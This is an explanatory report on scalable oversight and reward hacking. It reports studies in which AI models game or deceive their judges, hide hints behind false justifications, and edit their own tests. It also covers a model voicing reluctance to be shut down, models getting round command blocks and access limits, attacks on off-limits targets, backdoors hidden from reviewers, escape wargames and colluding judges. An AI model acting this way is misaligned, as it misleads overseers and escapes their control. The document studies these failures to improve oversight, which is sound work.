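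At least two companies have accidentally exposed their models' written reasoning to grading during training. OpenAI reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) that it had done this with several models, but found no clear sign that their reasoning had become less useful to monitors. It did not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects enough pressure of this kind to do damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* adds that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of three models to grading in 8% of training episodes.

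How much harm such grading does may depend on the kind of reward. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* distinguishes rewards that conflict with what a model needs to write from rewards that do not. In one experiment, a model had to keep track of a series of coin flips while being penalised for length. It eventually used abbreviations so short that a reader couldn't tell what it was tracking. Penalising a model for mentioning a shortcut that earns reward would create a similar conflict.

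Reasoning can become misleading even if nobody penalises it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded them for following the hints. The models often gave false justifications for their answers and did not mention the hints.

### Retraining the judge

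Developers can retrain the judge on the model's latest answers so that it learns from them, which it otherwise would not. Liu and colleagues recommend this, along with updating the judge's instructions and using several judges, but they did not test these remedies in training. After seeing deceptive answers in early experiments, they added warnings to the judges' instructions before the main runs, but the models learned to deceive the judges in a new way. They then rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to target the new deception, but the judge still failed to detect it.

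The Codenames study gives a little support for using evaluators that learn during training. Its critic model trained alongside the model that gave the clues. The critic's objections were random at first, and the overseer's scores were too high. The critic improved quickly, and the scores soon fell below the true ones. However, Codenames is a much easier case than open-ended writing, because a few comparisons are enough to tell whether an objection is right.

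A judge can learn to reject a deceptive answer only after somebody has recognised one. Liu and colleagues could recognise deceptive answers by reading them. Wen's evaluators often failed to within their time limit, so a new judge trained on their verdicts would have learned the same mistakes. A slower evaluator can examine a few answers at length and supply labels for training a faster judge, but the deception must be common enough to turn up among those few. In the earlier example, where the trick starts out in one answer in 100,000, someone who reads 100 answers has a 2% chance of seeing it at step 300 and about a 65% chance at step 700.

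If developers reward the judge whenever the work it approves turns out well, it may learn to approve everything from a more capable model. It would then no longer restrain that model.

Developers would probably have to keep retraining the judge for as long as the model trains, because a judge that has learned to reject one trick may soon face another. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that models applied exploits learned in one setting to new tasks, that these exploits could be taught to other models, and that exploits became more frequent as models grew more capable.

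### Keeping an evaluator out of training

Developers can check the model with a separate evaluator whose scores are kept out of training. This worked when Liu and colleagues trained models on judges without reasoning: the separate evaluator, called the reference judge, detected the reward hacking every time. It failed with the high-effort reasoning judges, which had learned to reason like the reference judge. Keeping an evaluator's scores out of training is therefore not enough, because its weaknesses must also differ from those of the training judge.

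A recent test by the UK's AI Security Institute gives another reason to be careful with related models. According to Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19% of those that contained a violation. When it could also read the full reasoning, it missed 51%, the opposite of what Guan and colleagues found with their monitors. OpenAI has not explained the result or published the number of records, so it is hard to know how general the result is. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

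Even a simple separate evaluator can do well if it has good evidence. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that GPT-4o was very effective at spotting reward hacking by a much more capable model in training when it read that model's written reasoning. Google deliberately protects this kind of evidence. According to its safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google uses its monitors' findings to repair flawed training environments but avoids training models directly against the monitors. thezvi notes that Gemini 4 Argon can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but it then does worse on hard tasks.

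Detectors that examine a model's internal activity are another option, but a detector that can spot a deliberately planted fault may miss one that training produced unintentionally. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had been almost perfect at recognising a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. On their own model, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, the detector did little better than chance.

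Keeping an evaluator completely separate from training is also difficult because developers use its results to decide which model to keep. Releasing the best-scoring of 16 versions favours versions the evaluator overrates, just as picking the best-scoring of many answers does. Choosing among 16 versions selects for the evaluator's errors far less strongly than training on a million of its scores, but the effect grows each time developers change their training in response to its results.

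### Stopping early

Stopping a run early limits how many verdicts a model can learn from. The evidence for doing this is strongest where reward hacking produces a visible peak. With Liu's non-reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose before they fell, so a developer who stopped at the peak would have kept the gains. In the Codenames study, rewarding the model for deceiving a careless overseer also made the true score rise and then fall.

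With high-effort reasoning judges there was no such peak, because the reference judge's scores were still rising when the model deceived it most. Stopping at 600 steps would have avoided the sudden rise, but only someone who already knew about the deception would have had a reason to stop then. The right number of steps also varies greatly between tasks. In *Steering RL Training*, a 4-billion-parameter model could solve programming problems or overwrite the function that tested its solutions. In every run, it learned to overwrite the function within about 80 to 100 steps, and by the end it did so 79% of the time.

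A sudden improvement is therefore a good moment to pause training and have people read the answers. In Liu's experiment, reading them would have exposed a deception that two capable judge models accepted.

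## Whether alignment holds when the AI is allowed to think longer

Developers who limit an AI so that an evaluator can keep up with it usually intend to lift the limit later. If the model behaves well throughout training, developers have seen it behave well only under the limit. How much of that good behavior carries over depends on what they change.

### Three ways to lift the limit

The simplest change is to give the same model more thinking time, for example by raising its limit from 1,000 reasoning tokens per answer to 100,000. The model's parameters stay the same, and its first 1,000 tokens will probably resemble those that evaluators have already seen, but evaluators have not seen how it reasons beyond that point. Developers can study this change fairly easily because they can raise the limit in a closed test before raising it for users.

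Developers can instead run many fast copies of the model together. A thousand copies, each still capped at 1,000 tokens, can do a million tokens of thinking in total. Evaluators have tested a copy working alone, but not one that receives plans and requests from 999 others. Lifting a speed limit has a similar effect, because the model produces far more outputs of the same quality in a day and an evaluator has less time for each.

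Training a more capable successor changes the most because it has new parameters. The old model's good behaviour is some evidence that the developers' methods work, but nobody has yet observed the new model.

### What a cap hides from the evaluator

A reasoning model generates each token based on the question and everything it has written so far. If training stops the model at 1,000 tokens, no reward depends on what it would do after 5,000. The behavior it learned in short reasoning will probably often carry over to longer reasoning, but training hasn't selected for that.

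Suppose a developer has two versions of a model that repairs programs. One never edits the tests that check its work. The other edits them whenever it has worked out how to do so unnoticed, which takes it 5,000 tokens of thinking. If training caps thinking below that length, both versions write the same honest repairs and earn the same scores, so training doesn't favor either one. Even an evaluator with 1,000 times the model's compute couldn't tell them apart, because their outputs are identical.

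The risk can also grow without any such threshold. Suppose every 1,000 tokens of thinking carries the same small chance of leading the model to a harmful plan that it then carries out. If developers check 3,000 capped answers and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that the chance is below about 0.1%. But at 0.1% per 1,000 tokens, an answer that takes 100,000 tokens would go wrong

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

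of the time. And this calculation assumes that late tokens are no more dangerous than early ones, which capped tests can't establish.

The chance might equally fall as the model thinks for longer, since it would have more time to notice that its developers would reject the plan. The argument therefore shows only that good behaviour under the cap leaves open how the model would behave beyond it, not that its behaviour would get worse.

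### Armstrong's argument that alignment depends on capacity

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason to expect trouble even from an AI whose goal never changes. His post *ALBA: can you be "aligned" at increased "capacity"?* discusses Christiano's scheme, in which each trusted model helps build a slower, more capable evaluator for the next model. Armstrong likes the scheme in practice, but he thinks it makes no sense in principle to call an agent "still aligned" after its capacity has grown, because he doesn't see how to define "aligned" separately from capacity.

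He imagines a reward, r, that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people have thought of. If nobody deliberately looks for extreme test cases as the scheme goes from one agent to the next, the developers can at best hope that the agents' rewards get closer to r.

Eventually one agent is powerful enough to take over the whole system. It does so with its supervisor's full agreement, because both have the same objective, r. It then pushes the world into circumstances that r was never meant for and keeps maximising r, probably with disastrous results.

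For example, r might be how content people say they are. A weak agent looks for ways to raise it and finds better meals, worth 3 points, and shorter commutes, worth 5. It chooses the commutes, and people are glad. A stronger agent also finds a drug, worth 100 points, that makes everybody report perfect contentment while they neglect everything else they care about. Both agents choose the option with the highest r, so the stronger one does harm only because it has more options.

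Armstrong gives several answers to the question of when the agents became misaligned. In one sense, the fault was there from the start, in the person whose idea of happiness did not cover such cases. Armstrong says the cause was an increase in capacity, not a drift in goals. A check for goal drift would find nothing wrong, and neither would an evaluator that also judged by r, however much more compute it had than the agents.

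### Christiano's reply

Christiano accepted in the comments that this was a likely place for his whole approach to break down. But he was using "aligned" in a different sense. He meant that an agent aligned at a certain capacity does its best, with the competence it has, to do what people want on every input it might receive, not just everyday ones.

He thought the objection fails under this definition. Suppose an agent is choosing what its successor should maximise. If people can clearly see that maximising r would serve their interests less well than leaving them in meaningful control, an agent that picks r has failed to do what they want. It was misaligned when it made that choice, before its successor gained any power. In the example, an agent trying to help would not tell its successor to maximise reported contentment.

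Christiano conceded that this could go wrong in other ways. The agent might not know how to tell its successor to leave people in control. It might be less capable than a person in some important respect, or training might have given it habits that work badly in new situations. He saw these as separate problems to work on one at a time, not as evidence that the concept is incoherent.

One commenter thought that a process like this will by default produce a reward that conflicts with human interests in ways people notice only after the consequences arrive. When people object, the AI would switch to the nearest strategy they haven't yet ruled out. It might also change what people want, by accident or on purpose, so the commenter thought keeping a person in the loop would give only superficial protection.

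Another commenter asked whether finding out what people really want, in every exotic circumstance, is any easier than assuming from the start that the first AI has a friendly goal. Christiano answered that an agent doesn't need to know this to be safe. He doesn't know what the people around him really want, even in mundane matters, but he can still try his best to help them get it, and he could do the same for an alien. He said that a model trained on labelled examples is basically trying to do what he wants and, in situations like those in its training, would kill him only through incompetence, though it might generalise catastrophically to situations it had never seen.

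Armstrong replied that this last remark probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano pointed out that such a failure can happen even if the developers train the agent on the correct reward. He would therefore treat it as part of the general problem of making machine learning reliable, separate from the problem of choosing rewards. Armstrong disagreed, saying that ALBA is needlessly complicated if the reward is correct, and that a scheme like ALBA might help to repair the reward if it isn't.

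One commenter argued that Armstrong's account left out the purpose of the slow evaluator. It considers more consequences than a person could, and does so more accurately, so its feedback should stay sound further and further outside ordinary circumstances. The commenter also noted that each agent learns only to earn the next reward, not to maximise a long-run total. All of its long-term planning comes from the evaluator, so the agent should be incompetent rather than dangerous in circumstances the evaluator doesn't understand. Armstrong answered that this was roughly how he would run ALBA in practice, but that the theory still relied on a concept he thought made little sense. Someone else recalled that Christiano had asked whether people can even define good behaviour for some very capable agents.

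Armstrong and Christiano largely agree that an agent's good behaviour may fail in circumstances unlike those of its training. They disagree about whether this is a flaw in the idea of alignment or in the training. In ordinary circumstances, an agent that tries to do what people want behaves like one that maximises r. So whoever is right, developers who want to lift a limit can't use tests under that limit to tell which agent they have. More thinking time should eventually reveal the difference, because the helpful agent would use the time to work out that people don't want the drug, while the other would use it to find the drug.

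### Experiments that vary thinking time

Several groups have measured how a model's behaviour changes with its thinking time, mostly within the range its developer offers. OpenAI's documentation lists five reasoning efforts for GPT-6.1 Sol, from low to max, and Google's describes low, medium and high thinking levels for its Gemini 4 models. Developers have already trained and tested their models across such ranges, so these experiments can't show what happens beyond them. A direct test would train a model under a cap of 1,000 tokens and then let it write 100,000, but none of the experiments described here did that.

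*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Claude and the open models had a reasoning budget in tokens, up to 16,384 for Claude Sonnet 4, while OpenAI's models ran at their low, medium and high settings. Fifteen of the tasks concerned safety. In one question, the model was told that its developers had built a better assistant and had decided to unplug the model, and it had to say whether it was okay with that.

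As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. For OpenAI's o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek's R1 it stayed between 71% and 72%. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to say it had no preferences about its own survival. When allowed to reason the longest, it often described a reluctance to stop operating, while also questioning whether that reluctance was real.

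This is weak evidence that longer thinking makes a model less safe. Gema and colleagues focused on this task because it showed a clear trend, while most of the other safety tasks gave flat or noisy results. Nobody tried to turn the model off, so the questions measured only what it said, and it is hard to know whether the quick denial or the long reflection better predicts how Sonnet 4 would act. The result does show that a model can answer differently after short and long reasoning, so a developer who tests only short reasoning may get a wrong impression.

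Longer reasoning also made models more likely to get trivial questions wrong. Gema and colleagues told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities, and asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only about 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. In their written reasoning, the models often reached the simple answer and then returned to the distractions.

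In another task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Opus 4 at first relied mostly on hours of study, which did predict the grades, but gave more weight to sleep and stress as it reasoned longer. Showing it some other students' grades largely corrected this. Long reasoning may therefore be more reliable when a model has examples to check itself against, though a developer can't supply examples for situations nobody has foreseen.

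### When both less and more thinking are safer

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, found a pattern that a test of only short and normal reasoning would have missed. They gave harmful requests to six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that had learned to reason from R1. They let the models reason normally, made them skip reasoning, gave them a single ready-made sentence of reasoning, or forced them to keep reasoning. In the last case, they removed the marker that ends the reasoning each time it appeared, sometimes adding a word such as "Wait", until they had done this ten times or the model had written 10,000 tokens.

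The table gives the percentage of safe responses to 310 harmful requests.

| Model size | No reasoning | One sentence | Normal reasoning | Forced longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 95.2 | 71.2 | 19.2 | 31.0 |
| 7 billion | 99.7 | 94.2 | 36.4 | 42.2 |
| 8 billion | 99.7 | 98.1 | 46.6 | 61.3 |
| 14 billion | 99.7 | 99.4 | 42.8 | 73.2 |
| 32 billion | 99.7 | 99.7 | 50.5 | 76.4 |
| 70 billion | 99.7 | 99.7 | 55.3 | 86.9 |

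Normal reasoning was the least safe setting for every model. Forcing the models to reason for longer made all six safer, the opposite of what a comparison between no reasoning and normal reasoning would have led one to expect. Longer reasoning helped much less on a second set of 250 requests, which were written to trick models into complying. The 70-billion-parameter model improved from 67.2% to 73.6%, and the 7-billion-parameter model only from 49.6% to 52.0%.

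The scoring exaggerates the safety advantage of skipping the reasoning. Jiang and colleagues judged the reasoning together with the answer, so a model that wrote no reasoning could be marked unsafe only for its answer. In a separate analysis of the R1 family, 22.4% of responses to the first set of requests had unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. Counting those responses as safe would reduce the gap but not eliminate it.

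Jiang and colleagues suggest that the forced reasoning gives a model a chance to reflect on what it has written and correct itself. The word "Wait" may also matter, because it prompts the model to reconsider, which ordinary extra time might not do. This experiment comes closest to lifting a limit, since it made the models continue past the point where they would have stopped. But they had all learned to write long chains of reasoning, and nobody had trained them under a cap. The experiment also measures only whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is weak evidence about whether it would form harmful plans of its own.

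### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Longer thinking is more worrying if it leads a model to the same bad conclusion every time than if it produces a different mistake in each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by asking each question at least 30 times and splitting the error:

error = bias² + variance

Bias comes from the mistakes a model makes consistently, and variance from the differences between its runs. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. In the simplest version of the formula, a model that answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 90% of the time has an error of 0.9, of which 0.81 is squared bias and 0.09 is variance, so its incoherence is 0.09/0.9 = 0.1. A model that answers wrongly 40% of the time has an error of 0.4, of which 0.16 is squared bias and 0.24 is variance, so its incoherence is 0.6.

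Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, the more incoherent its errors were. Hard questions alone would produce this pattern, because models reason longer about them. So for the science questions, they also compared the longer half of a model's answers to the same question with the shorter half. The longer answers were much more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

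Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, made the models more accurate and slightly less incoherent, except for Sonnet 4. A model that happens to think for a long time may be doing so because its reasoning has gone wrong, whereas a larger budget lets it correct mistakes. Developers who lift a cap on reasoning give the model more room for correction, but they also let runs that have gone wrong continue.

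Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of very capable AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they don't believe the models had learned from a badly chosen reward. Where the reward is wrong, they worry that the bias it causes will come to dominate as models improve and their other errors disappear. This is the case Armstrong describes, in which a capable agent reliably maximises r.

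### Models that notice the test

Raising the cap in a closed test works only if the model behaves there as it would in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra for three days before its release. In 41.1% of runs at the second-highest reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

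Part of this increase may come from longer reasoning giving a model more chances to mention the subject. But a model that thinks for longer also has more time to notice that a scenario is artificial. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given so much awareness of testing and so little time. Awareness of testing makes it harder to gain confidence that a model stays aligned when it thinks longer just by testing it with more and more thinking time.

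### Many copies

Like voting, averaging the answers of many copies does not remove the errors that all the copies share. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini, combining up to 32 of its answers to each science question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. For the model above that is wrong 40% of the time, averaging 32 answers would reduce the variance from 0.24 to 0.0075 and leave the squared bias at 0.16, so the incoherence would drop from 60% to about 4%.

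A group of AI copies that averages its answers is safer than any single copy if each copy is unreliable but harmless on average. But if the copies share a slight tendency towards something harmful, the group will follow it much more consistently than a single copy would, and tests of one copy could miss that tendency among its random errors. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical when an AI acts in the world, because it usually can't undo one attempt and try again.

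Copies that work together also send each other messages, and a model may act on messages it would never have received when working alone. OpenAI gave agents an ordinary browsing task in an environment where they could find a simulated message board. Messages on the board encouraged the agents to disclose private information, promise future favours or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the improper instructions in 52%. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, engaged with the board in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

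OpenAI designed and repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are much higher than they would be in normal use. The test also used planted messages instead of a group of cooperating copies. Even so, observing Sol only when it worked alone would not have revealed how readily it follows instructions from other agents.

### More capable successors

OpenAI's comparisons of Sol and Astra also provide evidence about successors. The table shows how often each model misbehaved in three tests, all run at maximum reasoning effort and without OpenAI's usual safeguards.

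| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second model that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits service during a nearly impossible hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra couldn't have learned to pass those specific tests. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. A more capable model doesn't necessarily behave worse. But all these rates compare one model with another, so they don't show how more thinking time affects either one.

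Another test shows how little a rate of zero guarantees. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled out internet access, it still did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so it isn't clear that it would do the same on a real network. But the situation was quite similar to OpenAI's hacking test, in which Astra had never attacked the off-limits service.

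Successors don't always improve either. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than one of the company's Opus models. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. The models' remaining errors became more consistent on the easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones.

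A fixed cap on reasoning can also become less restrictive when a new model replaces an old one. Astra could still do many more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from writing any reasoning. Work by the AI Security Institute suggests that the length of the tasks it can do without written reasoning, measured by the time a person would need, may have grown about tenfold. A limit of 1,000 reasoning tokens therefore restricts Astra much less than it restricted earlier models. As with Leong's slow hardware, developers would have to tighten the limit for each new model to keep it equally strict. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does, which makes that reasoning less trustworthy as evidence.

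## Raising the limit in steps while the evaluator stays ahead

Developers can raise the limit by some factor instead of removing it all at once. They can then test the system at the new limit with an evaluator that still uses more computation than the system does. If the system passes, it can help evaluate the next increase.

Suppose a model has passed its tests at 1,000 reasoning tokens per answer, and its developers want to reach a million in tenfold steps at a compute ratio of 20. The evaluator needs 200,000 tokens to judge an answer that took 10,000. Nobody has approved the model to think that long in one run, so the developers build the evaluator from 200 runs of 1,000 tokens, much as in iterated amplification. Once the model passes at 10,000 tokens, the next evaluator can use runs of that length.

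| Round | New limit | Evaluator | Tokens per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 tokens | 200 runs of 1,000 tokens | 200,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 tokens | 200 runs of 10,000 tokens | 2 million |
| 3 | 1 million tokens | 200 runs of 100,000 tokens | 20 million |

The model that needs 5,000 tokens to work out how to edit its own tests unnoticed would first edit them in round 1, during a test, while the evaluator has 20 times its computation. The evaluator might still miss it, because each of its runs is only a tenth as long as the model's reasoning, and many short runs can't always replace a long one. If the limit jumped straight to a million tokens, each run would be only a thousandth as long as the model's reasoning.

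The scheme works best if behaviour changes gradually. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes the related assumption that general ability will not jump suddenly when developers increase computing power and research effort gradually. Its safety methods then have to work only for the next few increases in scale, and developers can correct them along the way. But even if ability grows smoothly, behaviour may change abruptly. For example, a model that gets slightly better at recognising tests might become able to hide a fault successfully.

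### The chance that every round succeeds

A round succeeds if the system the developers approve is safe at the new limit. If each round has a 95% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all three succeed is 0.95³, or about 86%. Smaller steps are better only if they make each round more likely to succeed. Doubling the limit each time takes ten rounds to reach a thousandfold increase, so each round would need a 98.5% chance of success to give the same 86% overall. At 95% per round, the chance that all ten succeed would fall to 60%.

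The evaluators are probably not independent, because each one descends from the one before it. Their developers probably use similar data and methods, and even unrelated models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company matched even more often.

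Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent evidence a panel of judges provides. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 when they judged whether one sentence follows from another, so together they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts a different panel of ten at about 3.5. In that study, two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Successive versions of one developer's model may be similarly close.

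Shared mistakes hardly change the 0.86. If each round still fails 5% of the time, the chance that all three succeed ranges from 0.85, when the failures never coincide, to 0.95, when they always do. The chance would fall further if later rounds were harder. With success rates of 95%, 90% and 80%, it would be 0.68.

Shared mistakes matter much more when a fault is present from the start and developers hope some round will catch it. Suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance of missing the fault. Three independent evaluators would all miss it about once in 8,000 times, but three with the same blind spot would all miss it once in 20. In Kohli's panel, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

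### Testing evaluators against stronger models

The 95% in the example is invented. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate such numbers by having 14 models, now old, play games in which an evaluator tries to stop or expose an opponent. They call the evaluator the Guard and its opponent Houdini. Each model played both roles and received an Elo rating for each. If the evaluator's rating is G and the evaluatee's is H, the evaluator wins with probability

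1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings this is 50%, and an evaluator 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a model's rating to stay flat below some level of general ability, where the model can't play at all, and then to rise in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows. Beyond that point, further ability would make no difference, as with two perfect players of tic-tac-toe.

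They checked this shape on a version of Nim in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play, and the programs played each other. The ratings showed both plateaus and the slope, and the upper plateau began where models discovered the winning strategy. The fit was rougher among weaker models, perhaps because Arena votes reflect what people like as well as a model's ability.

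The four main games resemble oversight more closely. In Mafia, five villagers discuss and vote to try to identify a killer among them. In the debate game, a judge decides between two debaters who defend opposite answers. In the backdoor game, a model hides a fault in a program so that the program passes the usual tests but fails on one chosen input, and a reviewer looks for the fault. In the wargame, a fictional company's AI tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

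| Game | Change as models become more capable | Evaluator's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | The judge improves, the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Both sides improve, the model hiding the fault faster | 10.0% |
| Wargame | The monitor improves, the escaping AI hardly does | 9.4% |

These success rates already assume the best number of steps for each game. The 51.7% for debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The rates are also extrapolations, because the 14 models spanned only 274 Arena points and no actual pair was 400 points apart.

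The backdoor result is less alarming than its slope suggests. More capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the reviewer than those from weaker models. Their higher ratings therefore came from better programming, with no sign that they were better at hiding backdoors. The backdoors were also simpler than real attacks, which can be spread over several files.

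### The best number of steps

Engels and colleagues' main calculation concerns nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. In the simplest case, each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles. Let D be the gap in general ability between the first evaluator and the final evaluatee, and let S be the evaluator's head start, meaning how far its rating exceeds that of an equally capable evaluatee. If developers cross the gap in n equal steps, the evaluatee leads by D/n − S in each, and the chance that every step succeeds is

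(1 + 10^((D/n − S)/400))^(−n)

Suppose the gap is 1,000 points and the head start is 500.

| Steps | Evaluatee's lead in each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | −300 | 85% | 44% |
| 10 | −400 | 91% | 39% |
| 20 | −450 | 93% | 24% |

Five steps are best here. Fewer steps leave the evaluator facing an opponent too far ahead of it, while more steps add chances to fail and make each step only slightly safer. As the head start grows, the best number approaches D × ln(10)/400, or about six for this gap. If the evaluator has no head start over an equally capable opponent, a single step is best, because the evaluator is the weaker player in every game and would probably lose each extra one.

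In three of the four games, the best number of steps increased as the gap grew. In the fourth, backdoor code, it rose to two and then dropped back to one. The model hiding the fault gains more from extra ability than the reviewer does, so the reviewer's advantage disappears among stronger models.

The researchers' summary of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* says the evaluator's chances fall to almost nothing beyond a gap of about 1,000 Arena points. According to the full paper, debate instead levels off at about 50%, the success rate of a judge who guesses.

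### From general ability to thinking time

The games varied general ability by switching between models, and none matched a model against a copy of itself with a different thinking limit. Applying the calculation to a rising limit therefore assumes that extra thinking improves a model in both roles along the same curves as greater general ability does. The evaluator's extra runs would add to its head start, but only to the extent that many short runs can replace a long one.

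We also need to know how many points a tenfold increase in thinking adds. In the older Stockfish test, eight times as much thinking time added 218 points, or about 240 points for a tenfold increase. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would create a gap of about 720 points. But these figures are for chess, and the gain could be very different for finding hidden faults.

A more basic assumption is that an evaluator's success in one step produces a trustworthy evaluator for the next. The games didn't test this because they involved no training. Finding a backdoor wins the game for the reviewer, but it doesn't make the model that wrote the backdoor any more trustworthy. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured single steps and multiplied the results, whereas errors in a real series might compound or partly cancel out. The evaluatees were told to be deceptive, so the success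 rates may not hold for models that learned deception in training.

### What an approved model can pass on

In a similar approach that Google DeepMind calls bootstrapping, developers use the previous generation of AI, which they have already aligned, to judge the new one. One critic doubted that any fully aligned model exists to start from, and expected each new model to be at most as well aligned as the model that judged it, and probably less so.

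One of the plan's developers replied that alignment could either worsen or improve from one generation of models to the next. It could improve, the developer said, because a more powerful model may be better at finding situations in which it would misbehave, and developers could then train its successor on a wider range of such situations.

The reply is convincing for faults that a model can recognise once it sees them. A model that usually refuses to edit its tests but does so under an unusual instruction could help find that instruction, and its successor could learn to refuse in that case too. The reply is much less convincing when the model's standards are wrong. If the model considers editing tests acceptable, it can search thoroughly and still report no problem, and its successor would inherit the fault undetected.

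Weak judges may also reject real improvements. Kim, Garg and their co-authors found that a judge with no answer key underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks a right answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. As the limit is raised in steps, these errors could discourage the better reasoning that the extra thinking time was supposed to allow.

Developers can test the judge in each round on faults they have planted, which gives them an outside standard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends making these faults by changing real outputs only slightly, so that the judge can't tell them from genuine ones. A judge that deliberately covers for another model would have to keep quiet almost every time, because reporting even half the cases would probably be enough to train the behaviour away or reveal that the model is misaligned. The two models could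 still evade the tests by using a signal that no planted fault contains, though coordinating on one might be hard. The tests also cover only the faults that developers think to plant.

### Oversight as a budget

At a constant compute ratio, each tenfold increase in the limit means that every judgement takes ten times as much compute. With 20 billion tokens for judging in each round, the developers in the example could judge 100,000 answers in round 1, 10,000 in round 2 and 1,000 in round 3. They would therefore have the least evidence in round 3, when the system is most capable. If none of the 1,000 answers in that round is harmful, they can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about 0.3%.

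A project can't examine millions of actions at length, so in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris treats oversight as a question of how many resources to put into judging each action. He thinks researchers often overlook the option of collecting far fewer judgements and putting much more into each one. This could be the best choice if powerful models learn more from each judgement, and he wants research on how the balance between quality and quantity changes as models grow.

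The computation used for judging in training looks smaller when averaged over all the model's later use. A critic of Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments cited an estimate that a debate takes eight to ten times as much computation as asking the question directly, not counting the debaters' larger size. One of the researchers replied that developers would mainly use debate in training, so the extra computation would be needed only once. The trained model would then usually answer each question in a single run.

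Suppose developers judge a million answers in training at a compute ratio of 20. This takes as much computation as writing 20 million answers. If the model later writes 10 billion answers for users, the judging adds 0.2% to the computation used to write them. Judging all 10 billion at the same ratio would multiply that computation by 21. But the 0.2% covers only one round of training, and developers who raise the limit in steps need another round of judging at each new limit.

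### Judging everything or a sample

Running the judge can take a large share of the computing power used in training. Liu and colleagues, whose models learned to deceive their judges, used 32 A100 GPUs to train each model and another 32 to run the reasoning judge. A full run took about 120 hours, so the judge used about 3,840 GPU-hours.

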